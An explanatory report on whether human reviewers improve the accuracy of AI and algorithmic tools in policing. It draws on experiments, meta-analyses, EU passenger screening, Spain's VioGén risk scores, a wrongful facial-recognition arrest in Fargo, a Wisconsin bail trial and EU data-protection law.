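A reviewer can correct a machine's mistakes but can also throw out answers that were right. The effect on accuracy depends on how often the AI is right (*a*), the share of its errors that the reviewer catches (*c*) and the share of its right answers that the reviewer wrongly rejects (*r*). For yes-or-no outputs, where rejecting a wrong answer yields the right one, review raises accuracy only if

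*c*(1 − *a*) > *r* × *a*

Suppose a linkage tool predicts whether two burglaries have the same offender, and it is correct for 900 of 1,000 pairs. A reviewer checks every answer and catches 40 of the 100 errors.

| | Reviewer rejects 5% of right answers | Reviewer rejects 2% of right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right before review | 900 | 900 |
| Errors corrected | 40 | 40 |
| Right answers lost | 45 | 18 |
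| Right after review | 895 | 922 |

The break-even rejection rate is about 4.4%. That rate would fall to about 0.4% if the tool were right 99% of the time, so the reviewer of a very good tool must make almost no mistakes to break even.

By contrast, even an error-prone reviewer can make a list of flagged records more accurate when most of the flags are false. In the earlier trafficking example, only 18 of 418 flagged records were relevant. A reviewer who caught 40% of the false flags and rejected 5% of the true ones would remove 160 irrelevant records and lose about one relevant one.

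These sums treat all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose the 40 corrected errors were all false links to an innocent man, and the 45 lost answers were all true links. Review lowers accuracy but is still worthwhile if a false link does more than 1.125 times (45/40) as much harm as a missed one. With the more careful reviewer, who loses only 18 true links, review is worthwhile unless a missed link does more than about 2.2 times (40/18) as much harm as a false one. The police have to decide how much each kind of mistake matters, because an experiment can measure only the mistakes themselves.

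### Better than a person, worse than the machine

Few experiments report *c* and *r*, but many compare people working with AI to people alone and AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95% of the systems, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision.

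They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two average scores by the typical spread of scores. People with AI did better than people alone, with a *g* of 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 74% of people without it. However, people with AI did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, with a *g* of −0.23.

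The first comparison matters to a police force deciding whether to give its analysts a tool. The second comes closer to testing whether review improves the tool's output, but sometimes the person alone did better than the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore also split the results by which of the two was better alone. Adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own when the AI was better (−0.54), but the combination beat both when the person was better (0.46).

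Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. On two of these, the AI was right 73% of the time. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI's help, so their changes to its answers did more harm than good. They identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. To score 17 points higher than the AI alone, they must have corrected at least 63% of its errors (17 divided by 27). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

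The average was worse for tasks where people chose between set options (−0.27) than for tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image (0.19, too uncertain to distinguish from zero). Accepting or rejecting a proposed link is a choice between set options. Results varied widely between experiments, so none of these averages predicts how a particular intelligence unit would do.

### The same pattern with generative AI

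Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in their 2024 analysis, and found much the same pattern as before. There had been some reason to expect better results from newer systems. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that when the 2024 analysis included only studies from 2022–23, it found no overall gain or loss against the better of the human or AI alone.

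| Comparison | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The lower right figure is the least reliable because it comes from only 171 results. The new analysis also combines gains in speed, accuracy and creative quality. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only a sample of 30 papers at each stage. Still, the two analyses cover largely separate experiments, and nothing in the new one suggests that better AI has solved the problem.

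*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) offers a more hopeful interpretation of the older experiments. Most of them never told participants whether their answers were right, so participants had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. There is tentative evidence that results were better in the experiments that did. The criticism is fair, but intelligence analysts often work without feedback too, because a burglary may never be solved. The discouraging average result may therefore apply fairly well to intelligence work, unless a unit trains its analysts on solved cases.

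In 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This was an exploratory finding, and the experiments may have differed in other ways. The finding suggests letting a tool extract phone numbers while the analyst judges what the calls mean, instead of having both judge the same link.

### Judging before seeing the answer

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested whether people judge better if they commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. They asked 150 members of the public in Spain to read witness statements about three defendants and rate each defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI system also assessed each case, and in the last one it contradicted the witnesses.

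Of the participants who judged that case before seeing the AI's wrong assessment, 66% gave the answer that the statements supported, compared with 37% of those who saw the assessment first. The participants who judged first then saw the assessment and had to confirm or change it. At that step, 43% of them gave the right answer, which was not significantly better than the other group's 34%.

Of the 150 participants, only 25 accepted the AI's wrong assessment. Another 58 gave the right answer, so the other 67 must have chosen "medium". Agudo and colleagues count these answers as inaccurate, but in intelligence work a "medium" could be useful if it led someone to look for more information. It would be harmful if the unit just recorded the link as possible and left an innocent man on the list.

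In a second experiment, 260 people rated the probability of guilt in nine cases on a scale from 0 to 100. When the statements pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who gave a rating before seeing the AI's assessment averaged 18, compared with 28 for those who had already seen it. Once everyone had seen the assessment and had to confirm or change it, only about three in ten people in each group correctly judged all three cases the AI had got wrong.

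A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before accepting an answer. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. Those who answered before seeing a wrong AI suggestion did better and followed it less, though no group completely avoided being misled. In a similar experiment by Green and Chen, people made predictions about defendants awaiting trial. They were most accurate when they made a prediction before seeing the algorithm's and then revised their own.

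The evidence is therefore mixed on whether reviewers make better final decisions when they judge a case before seeing the AI's output. Judging first does leave a record of the reviewer's independent view, which shows where the reviewer and the AI disagreed. Agudo and colleagues suggest that the AI should give a second opinion after the person has judged, and that someone else should settle any disagreement, though they did not test that last step in their experiments.

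### Reviewers can miss the biggest errors

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people, most of them students in Zurich, to predict how American pupils had done in a maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each pupil and a recommendation from either a statistical model or another person. The researchers let 184 participants adjust the recommendation before submitting it.

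Participants made the predictions less accurate by adjusting them. They were also less likely to adjust a recommendation with a large error than one with a small error, and their changes to recommendations with large errors tended to be smaller. This happened with both human and model recommendations.

A likely reason is that the participants and the model had the same information. If a pupil with a weak profile did unusually well, the profile would mislead both. The same could happen to an analyst who checks the link to Daniel Marsh by rereading the van sighting that the tool used. A unit that wants reviewers to catch more errors should give them access to information the tool did not use and time to check it.

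### Faces with a machine's answer on the screen

Many experiments on how people review a machine's answer use face matching, in which people decide whether two photographs show the same person. The task differs from intelligence analysis, but it has a right answer and people find it surprisingly hard.

*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an early study with a fictitious algorithm that gave the right answer for 60% of pairs, a wrong answer for 20% and no answer for the rest. People followed its labels even when told to ignore them. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, showed 376 volunteers similar labels and found the same influence whether the volunteers believed a computer or a person had made the decision. A second officer who sees a colleague's verdict may therefore be no more independent than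 one who sees the software's verdict.

Later studies used the output of real algorithms. In *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) showed people in London 160 pairs of faces, of which only 16 were mismatches. The algorithm was right about every pair, and the researchers told participants that it had been over 99.9% accurate on earlier tests. No participant matched its score. Because the algorithm made no errors, accuracy fell whenever a participant overruled it.

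In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) gave 94 participants an algorithm that was about 93% accurate. They described it as 95% accurate in one block of trials and 70% accurate in another, and gave no figure in a third. When participants thought it was 70% accurate, they did better on the pairs it got wrong and worse on the pairs it got right. The lower figure made them more sceptical of the algorithm whether it was right or wrong, which raised both *c* and *r*. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the 70% and 95% conditions.

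In a fourth block, participants worked without AI, and 30 of the 94 beat the algorithm's accuracy. The same number beat it with help from a supposedly 95% accurate system. Each score covers only 48 pairs, so luck probably helped some of these people. But *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* identifies a skilled group who did better with the algorithm than the algorithm did alone, although the average participant did worse than the algorithm. Choosing reviewers for their measured ability could therefore help more than telling all staff to be careful.

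Police searches are riskier than one-to-one checks because the real offender may not be among the candidates. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* reproduced this situation with an unknown offender and three innocent candidates. In one task, the researchers assigned similarity scores at random, and participants judged candidates with high scores to look more like the offender. In that task, 74% of participants identified an innocent person as the offender, though some would probably have done so without the scores. In another task, the researchers randomly described one candidate as having committed similar crimes before. Participants rated that person as more similar to the offender and wrongly chose him more often, which is the danger that Marsh's old convictions create.

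### Cognitive surrender

"Cognitive surrender" is a recent term for accepting an AI's answer instead of thinking the question through. *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* (Vagle, 2026) applies the term to police work and begins with the case of Angela Lipps. Officers arrested her in Tennessee in July 2025 after facial recognition software linked her to bank fraud in North Dakota. She had proof that she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud and had never been to North Dakota, but she spent more than five months in jail before a judge dismissed the charges.

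The term describes the danger well but does not fit most of the experiments. In Agudo and colleagues' first experiment, only 17% of participants accepted the wrong assessment outright, and Mueller and colleagues' participants overruled a perfect algorithm. People in these studies mostly gave the machine's answer some weight but judged poorly how much it deserved.

The Lipps case does not show what the officers were thinking either. Vagle says it is unclear how much independent corroboration there was between the software search and the warrant. If nobody was assigned to check where Lipps was on the day of the fraud, telling officers to think harder would not have fixed the problem.

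### Explanations and warnings

The 2024 analysis found that neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference, though developers often hope that explanations will help people catch errors. The 2026 analysis found that people using generative AI had a larger gain over people working alone when the AI explained its answer. Vaccaro and colleagues do not report a similar gain over whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI.

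Language models' explanations may be more useful than those of older systems because they can include reasons and facts that a reader can check. But a fluent explanation may also make a wrong answer more convincing. The 2026 result is an average across different experiments and does not show which effect would be stronger in police work. A useful test would attach explanations to outputs already known to be wrong and measure how many of the errors reviewers catch.

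*Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that a warning reduced how much people adopted an AI's bias in a simulated medical task. The participants were not medical experts, and their willingness to follow the AI did not clearly depend on whether it produced false positives or false negatives. Trained staff might weigh the two kinds of error differently. Any police trial of such warnings should also count the correct AI answers that reviewers reject, since Kokje and colleagues' participants became more sceptical of correct answers too.

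### Errors that fit a stereotype

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) tested whether people trust an algorithm more than a human expert. They gave participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence, and attributed it either to an algorithm or to an expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it was attributed to an algorithm than when it was attributed to an expert.

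A second experiment varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, a pattern called selective adherence. Again, this happened whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. A third experiment, with civil servants, did not find the same pattern. Agudo and colleagues describe a similar result from Green and Chen, whose participants relied more on an algorithm when it rated a black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk.

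An average catch rate can hide this kind of bias. If reviewers caught 50% of false links to people in one ethnic group and 30% in another of the same size, the overall rate would be 40%. The second group would then have a larger share of the remaining false links, even if the tool had treated both groups equally. Police should therefore measure *c* and *r* separately for each group.

### Does a duty to review protect bad tools?

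Ben Green argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) that such policies can do harm. They let governments use algorithms that may be inaccurate or unfair as long as a person can overrule them. But people cannot reliably detect the algorithms' errors, so the requirement makes the algorithms look safer than they are and helps to legitimise them, while officials who miss errors may take the blame. Green wants public bodies to show that both the algorithm and the proposed oversight work before adopting them.

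Sele and Chugunova's experiment provides some evidence that control over an algorithm's recommendations can reassure people without improving accuracy. When participants could not adjust a recommendation, they chose the algorithm over an equally accurate person 66% of the time. Letting them adjust it raised this by seven percentage points. It also raised their average confidence in their predictions from 41 to 48 out of 100, although their adjustments made the predictions worse. The participants were choosing help with a test, so the results may not apply to a police force buying software.

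Human review serves purposes that most experiments leave out. In the Marsh case, someone has to be able to consider the receipt for the van he sold and answer for the decision to stop him. Removing the reviewer would not make the tool fairer. Unaided analysts would not necessarily do better either, since people with AI outperformed people alone in both of Vaccaro and colleagues' analyses.

This is a good reason to keep a reviewer, but it does not answer Green's main point. If a tool would be unacceptable without review, the police need evidence that their reviewers catch its errors, and merely having reviewers does not provide it.

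### Can volunteers stand in for analysts?

Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public doing short tasks. Mueller and colleagues' participants judged 162 pairs of faces twice in an average of 22 minutes, or about four seconds per judgement. The analysts in Woodhams and colleagues' study had far more time and could consult other databases, so they had a better chance of finding errors that nobody could spot from a pair of photographs.

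Experience alone is a poor predictor of face-matching ability. Mueller and colleagues cite studies in which passport officers and notaries matched faces no better than untrained people, though German passport officers did better than novices in one study. Specialist facial examiners reliably do well. In the 2026 analysis, people recruited through online work platforms benefited less from AI than other participants, so experiments that rely on them may make AI assistance look less useful than it would be to trained staff.

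Errors are also rarer in real work than in many experiments, and people miss a larger share of them when they are rare. In one study, people missed 25% of mismatched pairs when half the pairs were mismatches, but nearly 50% when only 10% were. Mueller and colleagues say that professionals show this effect too. An analyst who reviews a good tool will rarely see an error, so *c* may fall as the tool improves, which is also when rejecting right answers does the most harm.

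A police unit therefore needs to measure its own reviewers, and a small trial will not be enough. In a trial with 100 correct outputs, a reviewer who wrongly rejects 2% of them would reject about two, and one who wrongly rejects 5% would reject about five, a difference that chance could easily produce. The unit would need several hundred correct outputs to tell these reviewers apart, mixed with a good number of known errors to measure how many they catch.

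## What do human reviewers do with algorithmic flags in real operations?

Police forces and border agencies can rarely plant errors and count how many their reviewers catch, as researchers can in an experiment. They may know how often their staff reject or change an output (the override rate), but they seldom know whether the staff were right. The evidence in this section comes from airline passenger screening in the European Union, domestic violence risk scores in Spain, a wrong facial recognition match in North Dakota and a court in Wisconsin. Of these, only the passenger screening is close to intelligence analysis.

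### Screening air passengers

Airlines keep a passenger name record (PNR) for each booking on a flight into or out of the EU, with details such as the route, travel agent, baggage and payment method. Under a 2016 directive, airlines send these records to a Passenger Information Unit in the country concerned 24 to 48 hours before departure. The unit's software checks each record against databases of wanted people and of lost or stolen travel documents. It can also apply targeting rules, which pick out patterns such as a last-minute ticket, paid for in cash, on a route that drug traffickers use. A member of the unit then examines every match and either discards it or passes it to the police, customs or another authority.

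The European Commission's evaluation of the directive, *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020), gives the share of passengers who reached each stage. The last row can be calculated from the other two.

| | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers flagged by software | 0.25% | 0.59% |
| Passengers passed on after review | 0.04% | 0.11% |
| Share of flags that reviewers dismissed | 84% | 81% |

In 2019, the software flagged 590 of every 100,000 passengers, and reviewers dismissed about 480 of those flags.

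Some of these dismissals must have been easy. A passenger may have the same name as a wanted man, and a reviewer can often separate the two by comparing dates of birth or contact details. Matches to a targeting rule are harder because the traveller does fit the rule, for example by paying cash for a late ticket, and the reviewer has to decide whether the trip is suspicious. In one case a national authority reported to the Commission, a rule suggested that a passenger might be heading for a terrorist training camp. Analysts found many earlier trips to the same place in the person's travel history, with attempts to hide the final destination. The authorities later confirmed that the passenger belonged to a violent extremist organisation.

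That example shows how a review can work, but national authorities chose it because it was a success. The yearly percentages combine name matches with rule matches, so they do not show how reviewers cope with rule matches, the harder of the two.

The units often don't find out either. In some countries the police tell them little about what happened after a referral, and the Commission lists confidentiality, data protection and unfinished investigations among the reasons. In one country the authorities believed they had no legal basis for giving feedback on individual cases.

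Belgium does publish some outcomes. According to The Brussels Times' *Belgium made 80 arrests last year by analysing passenger data* (2026), the Belgian unit sent 4,087 alerts to other authorities in 2025, and 313 of them (about 8%) led to an arrest, an interrogation or a detention. Customs officers carried out 1,177 inspections based on the unit's data and found something in 526 of them (45%). Police may choose to watch a traveller without making an arrest, so the other 92% of alerts were not necessarily mistakes. The customs figure is easier to interpret because searching a suitcase shows immediately whether there is anything to find. Neither figure covers the passengers whom the unit dismissed, so nobody can tell how many smugglers the reviewers let go.

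### How the Court of Justice used the figures

A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged its country's passenger-data law, and the case reached the EU's highest court. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022) drew on the Commission's percentages to find that "at least five out of six" people identified by the software in 2018 and 2019 proved to be wrong matches. (That is right for 2018 and slightly too high for 2019.)

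The judges did not strike the directive down. They accepted that so many false positives limit the screening's suitability, but noted that it had already identified passengers who posed a real risk. They held that its suitability "essentially depends" on the human review working properly.

The directive already required a person to review each match, and the Court specified what the review must involve. Each unit needs clear, objective criteria to help staff decide whether a match concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the process discriminates. Staff must document their reviews and may pass on a match only if it gives grounds for reasonable suspicion. The authority that receives the match must give the reviewer's conclusion priority over the software's. The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human review,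 because the individual review could become pointless if nobody can work out why a program produced a match.

EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court*, a response from a network of digital rights groups, argues that five wrong matches in six should have been enough to show that the screening is unsuitable. This goes too far if a wrong match only leads an official to read a booking and close the file. But that reading is itself an intrusion, and the Court acknowledged that each match leads to a careful analysis of the person's data. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, makes the stronger criticism that the Court never said how many false positives would be too many.

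The Court's conclusion also depends on reviewers having been right to dismiss these matches, but the only proof that the matches were wrong is that reviewers dismissed them. The figures show that staff think many of the software's matches are not worth pursuing, but they cannot show whether the staff are right.

### Domestic violence scores in Spain

Spanish police usually accept the risk level that an algorithm assigns when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a fixed questionnaire with her answers, and VioGén, a system that the Interior Ministry has run since 2007, uses them to calculate the risk level, which determines what protection she gets. Officers may overrule it if the evidence contradicts it, but The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that, according to officials, they accept it about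 95% of the time.

Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* gives the same 95% figure. Eticas, a non-profit organisation that audits algorithms, concludes that in practice officers leave the decision to the software. In a text reproduced by the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI harms, it adds that when officers change a score they only raise it, and that they do so less often when they feel overworked. The ministry had refused to give Eticas access to its data. According to an elDiario.es article in the same database, it dismissed the audit for relying on 31 interviews when police had carried out more than five million assessments. The small number of interviews is a fair objection to the finding about overwork, but not to the 95% figure, which officials themselves give.

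About 8% of women whom the algorithm placed at negligible risk, and 14% of those it placed at low risk, later reported that they had been harmed again. Officers raise 5% of scores overall. If they raise low scores at the same rate, they would raise the scores of five in every 100 low-risk women. Even if all five were among the 14 who later reported further harm, officers would have missed the other nine.

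The Star also cites a New York Times finding that, in a judicial review of 98 killings, VioGén had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. This does not prove that the scores are worthless, because if most women who report violence receive a low score, many of the victims will have had one even if the system ranks risk fairly well. Judging the scores would require knowing how often women at each level were killed.

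If police protection keeps a woman with a high score from harm, her score will later look like a false alarm. Some women who suffer further violence never report it, so any low scores they were given will look correct.

A low override rate also has a more innocent explanation here than in most systems, because the officer who reviews the score also filled in the questionnaire. If the woman seemed terrified, that impression may already have influenced how the officer recorded her answers, leaving less to correct. But for the same reason, a misunderstanding in the interview affects both the score and the review. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, which describes the system's performance as reasonable, reports that few officers have training in gender-based violence and that some rely on the result blindly. The woman could correct a misunderstanding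 if she saw the result, but Eticas found that only 35% of women knew their score.

### The arrest of Angela Lipps

People in the experiments had seconds or minutes to judge a face. Detectives in Fargo, North Dakota, had weeks and still misidentified Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman whose case Vagle describes. In spring 2025 they were looking for someone who had used a false military ID in several bank frauds, and facial recognition software returned Lipps as a possible match. A detective compared the suspect's image with her driving licence and social media photos, and the police obtained a warrant. US marshals arrested her on 14 July. According to FindLaw, she was held without bail because the warrant described her as a fugitive.

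Reports differ about which image the software searched. FindLaw describes surveillance footage, while IBTimes UK's *Grandma Jailed for 5 Months After Facial Recognition Error* says it was the photo on a fake ID. This matters because the photo on a fake ID might not show the person who carried it.

Comparing the match with more photos of Lipps could do very little to confirm it, because the software had selected her for looking like the suspect, and even a wrong match from a large collection of photographs will usually look convincing. The comparison probably felt like verification, but the detective needed evidence that didn't depend on her face.

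| Missing step | What happened | What it could have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Find out which system made the match | The police chief learned only in March 2026 that it was a nearby department's software, not a state database | How reliable the match was, and which photos the software had searched |
| Look for evidence other than her appearance | The reported comparison was between photographs | That nothing else tied her to Fargo |
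| Check where she was | Police apparently did not look at her bank records before they sought the warrant | Transactions in Tennessee, more than 1,200 miles away |
| Ask her | No substantive interview took place until 19 December | That she said she had never been to North Dakota, and could prove where she was |

The interview date comes from *Fargo Facial Recognition Misidentification Jailed Tennessee Woman for Nearly Six Months*, a Particle.news summary of other reporting, which also gives her time in the Tennessee jail as 108 days. If both are right, she then spent about seven weeks in North Dakota before anyone questioned her properly. A&E Crime + Investigation, citing a fundraising page that her lawyer verified, reports that a detective saw the problem after only five minutes of conversation. She left jail on 24 December. The Jerusalem Post notes that the charges were dismissed without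 prejudice, which means prosecutors could bring them again.

The department at first said it had used the right safeguards. Its chief, Dave Zibolski, then admitted mistakes at a press conference in March 2026 and announced new rules for facial recognition, according to MPR News (2026). His interim successor later told A&E that the initial investigation "could have been more complete".

ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* lists other known American cases like Lipps's that followed a facial recognition match. The list is good evidence that review can fail badly, but it cannot show how often, because matches that a detective checks and rejects do not make the news.

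### A randomised trial in a Wisconsin court

None of these cases shows what the officials would have decided without the software. Ben-Michael, Greiner and Imai (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, addressed that problem with a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score for people awaiting trial, in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge had to decide whether to impose cash bail, which is money a defendant must put up to be released. In randomly chosen cases, the judge saw the recommendation based on the score.

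Randomisation solves a problem that affects almost all field evidence about risk. If a judge imposes bail on someone who then stays out of trouble, nobody can know whether that person would have behaved as well without it. This makes the judge's mistakes hard to count, but we can still compare two groups, as these invented figures show.

| | 1,000 cases without the score | 1,000 cases with the score |
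|---|---|---|
| Judge imposes cash bail | 300 | 280 |
| Judge releases without it | 700 | 720 |
| Released people who get into trouble | 100 | 95 |

Let *N* be the number in each group who would get into trouble if released without cash bail. Nobody can observe *N*, but random selection makes it about the same in both groups. Without the score, the judge wrongly releases 100 people. The other *N* − 100 who would get into trouble must be among the 300 given cash bail, so the judge imposes bail unnecessarily on 300 − (*N* − 100) = 400 − *N* people. The total is 500 − *N* mistakes. With the score, the same calculation gives 95 + (375 − *N*) = 470 − *N*. The score therefore prevents 30 mistakes, whatever *N* is.

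In the real trial, the recommendations did not make the judge's bail decisions more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that an algorithm deciding by itself, using either the risk score or a large language model, would have done worse than the judge.

This differs from the typical laboratory result, in which people do better with AI than alone. One possible reason is that the score mostly condenses facts already in the case file, so it gives the judge little new information. The advice may also have improved some decisions and worsened others, so an average effect of zero does not mean that the judge ignored it.

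The trial tested only one instrument in one county, and its count of mistakes treated an unnecessary bail order and a harmful release as equally bad. A judge with a case file and a duty to decide is also in a different position from an analyst with a list of possible links. However, the result fits the wider evidence from courts. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews research on risk assessment in criminal justice and concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Dyevre separates three questions that are often confused: whether a tool predicts well, whether it predicts better than a person, and whether it changes what the person decides. A police force that buys a tool because it predicts well still doesn't know whether it predicts better than its staff or will change their decisions.

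### Why an override rate proves little

The 81% dismissal rate in passenger screening and the 5% change rate in Spain are not reliable evidence of vigilance or negligence, because each rate combines the errors that staff catch with the right answers that they reject. A high rate may mean that careful staff are correcting a poor tool, or that staff distrust a good one. A low rate is also ambiguous, like a low correction rate in a version log.

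Suppose that 50 of the 590 passengers flagged in every 100,000 deserve further attention, and that 100 of every 1,000 Spanish risk scores are too low. The 50 and the 100 are invented. The table compares skilled reviewers with reviewers who pick cases at random, using the override rates reported for the real systems.

| | Skilled reviewers | Random reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger flags dismissed | 480 of 590 | 480 of 590 |
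| Passengers of real interest passed on | 50 of 50 | about 9 of 50 |
| Risk scores raised | 50 of 1,000 | 50 of 1,000 |
| Scores that were too low and got raised | 50 of 100 | about 5 of 100 |

The override rates are identical in the two columns, so someone who saw only those rates could not tell the experts from the people tossing coins. A target override rate would make matters worse, because staff required to override 10% of outputs can meet it by rejecting correct ones.

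Changes in the rate and differences between reviewers are more informative, though they are only a reason to investigate. If officers raise fewer scores in busy weeks and the cases have not changed, they are probably checking less. If one reviewer dismisses 95% of flags and a colleague with similar cases dismisses 60%, at least one of them is probably making many mistakes.

To settle the matter, an agency has to find out what was true in a sample of cases, including flags the reviewer accepted and flags the reviewer dismissed. Passenger units could do this most easily for name matches, since a passport check at the border will often show whether the traveller is the wanted person. It is harder for targeting rules, because following up dismissed flags would mean investigating passengers whom an official has just cleared. A second reviewer could instead look at some of the dismissed flags without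 knowing the first decision. Frequent disagreement between the two reviewers would show that the review is unreliable, though agreement would not prove that they were right.

In Spain, withholding the score from some officers to measure its effect could put women in danger. The police could run a safer trial by randomly selecting some women with low scores for an extra assessment by a specialist. Nobody would lose protection. If these women later suffered less violence than other women with low scores, the police would know that the ordinary review was missing too much.

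Detectives who use facial recognition could record every match they receive, how they checked it, and how the case ended. Calculating an error rate from a count of wrongful arrests requires the total number of matches, including those the detectives rejected.

### When review catches errors

None of these settings offers proof, but comparing the reviewers' tasks helps explain why some reviews probably filter errors better than others.

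| Output | What the reviewer has to decide | Information beyond the output | If the reviewer does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger's name matches a wanted person | Are they the same person? | Date of birth, contact details | The match goes no further |
| Passenger fits a targeting rule | Is the trip suspicious? | Travel history | The match goes no further |
| VioGén score | Is the woman in more danger than the score suggests? | Her own account, much of it already in the score | The score stands |
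| Face match in Fargo | Did Lipps commit the fraud? | Bank records and her own account, which police used too late | Police have no warrant |
| Pretrial score | Will the defendant get into trouble if released? | The rest of the case file | The judge still has to decide |

Reviewers do best when they can look up the answer, such as whether a passenger is the man on the list. An officer who has to judge whether a husband will attack his wife again can't check the answer on the day. In Fargo, the detective seems to have asked whether Lipps looked like the suspect, when it would have been more useful to ask whether she had been in the city.

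Information that the tool did not use also helps, as Sele and Chugunova's results suggested. A passenger's date of birth can overturn a name match, and Lipps's bank records overturned a face match, which more photographs of her could not have done. In the pretrial case, the judge may have known things about defendants that the score left out, which would help explain why the algorithm did worse alone.

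Reviewers need time to question a flag, but having time doesn't ensure that they will. In October 2025 an AI camera in Baltimore mistook a teenager's crisp packet for a gun, and police with drawn weapons had him on his knees within moments. Writing about the case in Salon, Lungu and Johnson argue that once a system signals a threat, people stop asking how certain it is and start asking how to respond. An officer arriving at a possible shooting has little chance to reverse that shift. Fargo's detectives were under no such pressure, yet the same shift seems to have happened there over several weeks.

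The last column of the table may matter as much as any of this. An official in a passenger unit has to find a reason before a flag can go any further, whereas a Spanish officer has to find a reason to depart from the score. Leaving things as they are usually takes less effort, so an agency should decide which outcome it wants when the reviewer is tired or busy. Requiring someone to act before a flag goes further would not have protected Lipps, because someone did ask for a warrant.

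An intelligence unit can build these conditions into its routine. In the Daniel Marsh case, a supervisor who asks the analyst whether the burglary link seems sound will probably hear that it does. If the unit's rules keep a link out of the briefing until someone has checked who owned the van on the day of the sighting, the analyst has a specific question to answer from a source the tool did not use. The unit can also count how often that check invalidates a link, which would be more informative than an override rate.

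## What does the law require of human review?

Most legal duties to provide human review begin only when a person or a machine makes a decision about someone. An intelligence unit that checks who owned a van before it briefs officers is therefore probably following its own policy rather than a legal duty. Police can usually describe a score or a ranked list as preparation for an officer's later decision. If a court accepts that description, the person on the list loses most of the protection that the law gives to people subject to automated decisions.

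### When a score counts as a decision

The leading case, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, concerned a woman who could not get a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a lender negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but, citing trade secrecy, refused to say which facts it had used or how it weighted them. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. A police force could give much the same answer about an AI tool used by its analysts.

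Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, restricts certain automated decisions. The Court read it as setting three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects for the person or affect them to a similar degree. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using personal data automatically to assess or predict something about a person.

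Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically, but it was less clear whether a score was a "decision". The Court held that the term is broad enough to include the result of a calculation. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. The score therefore played "a determining role" and was itself a decision, even though the bank was the one that refused the loan.

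The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic to the woman. The bank would have to explain but generally could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

Once a score counts as a decision, Article 22 prohibits it unless it is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must at least be able to give their view, contest the result and get a human to intervene. The Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave, according to a December 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog. The ruling therefore does not make every influential score a decision, and the Court gave no figure for how often others must follow a score before it plays a determining role.

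### From credit scores to police scores

When police in the EU process personal data to prevent or investigate crime, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 applies instead of the GDPR. Article 11 of the directive, as reproduced in the legal database Better Regulation, requires EU countries to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. A country can make an exception by law if it provides appropriate safeguards, but the only safeguard Article 11 specifically requires is a right to human intervention. The directive mentions the chance to give one's view or challenge the decision only in its preamble, which helps courts interpret the article but does not create a separate right.

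Article 11 also bans profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of sensitive data such as ethnicity or religion. This ban is not limited to fully automated decisions, so it can apply to a ranked list that an analyst reviews.

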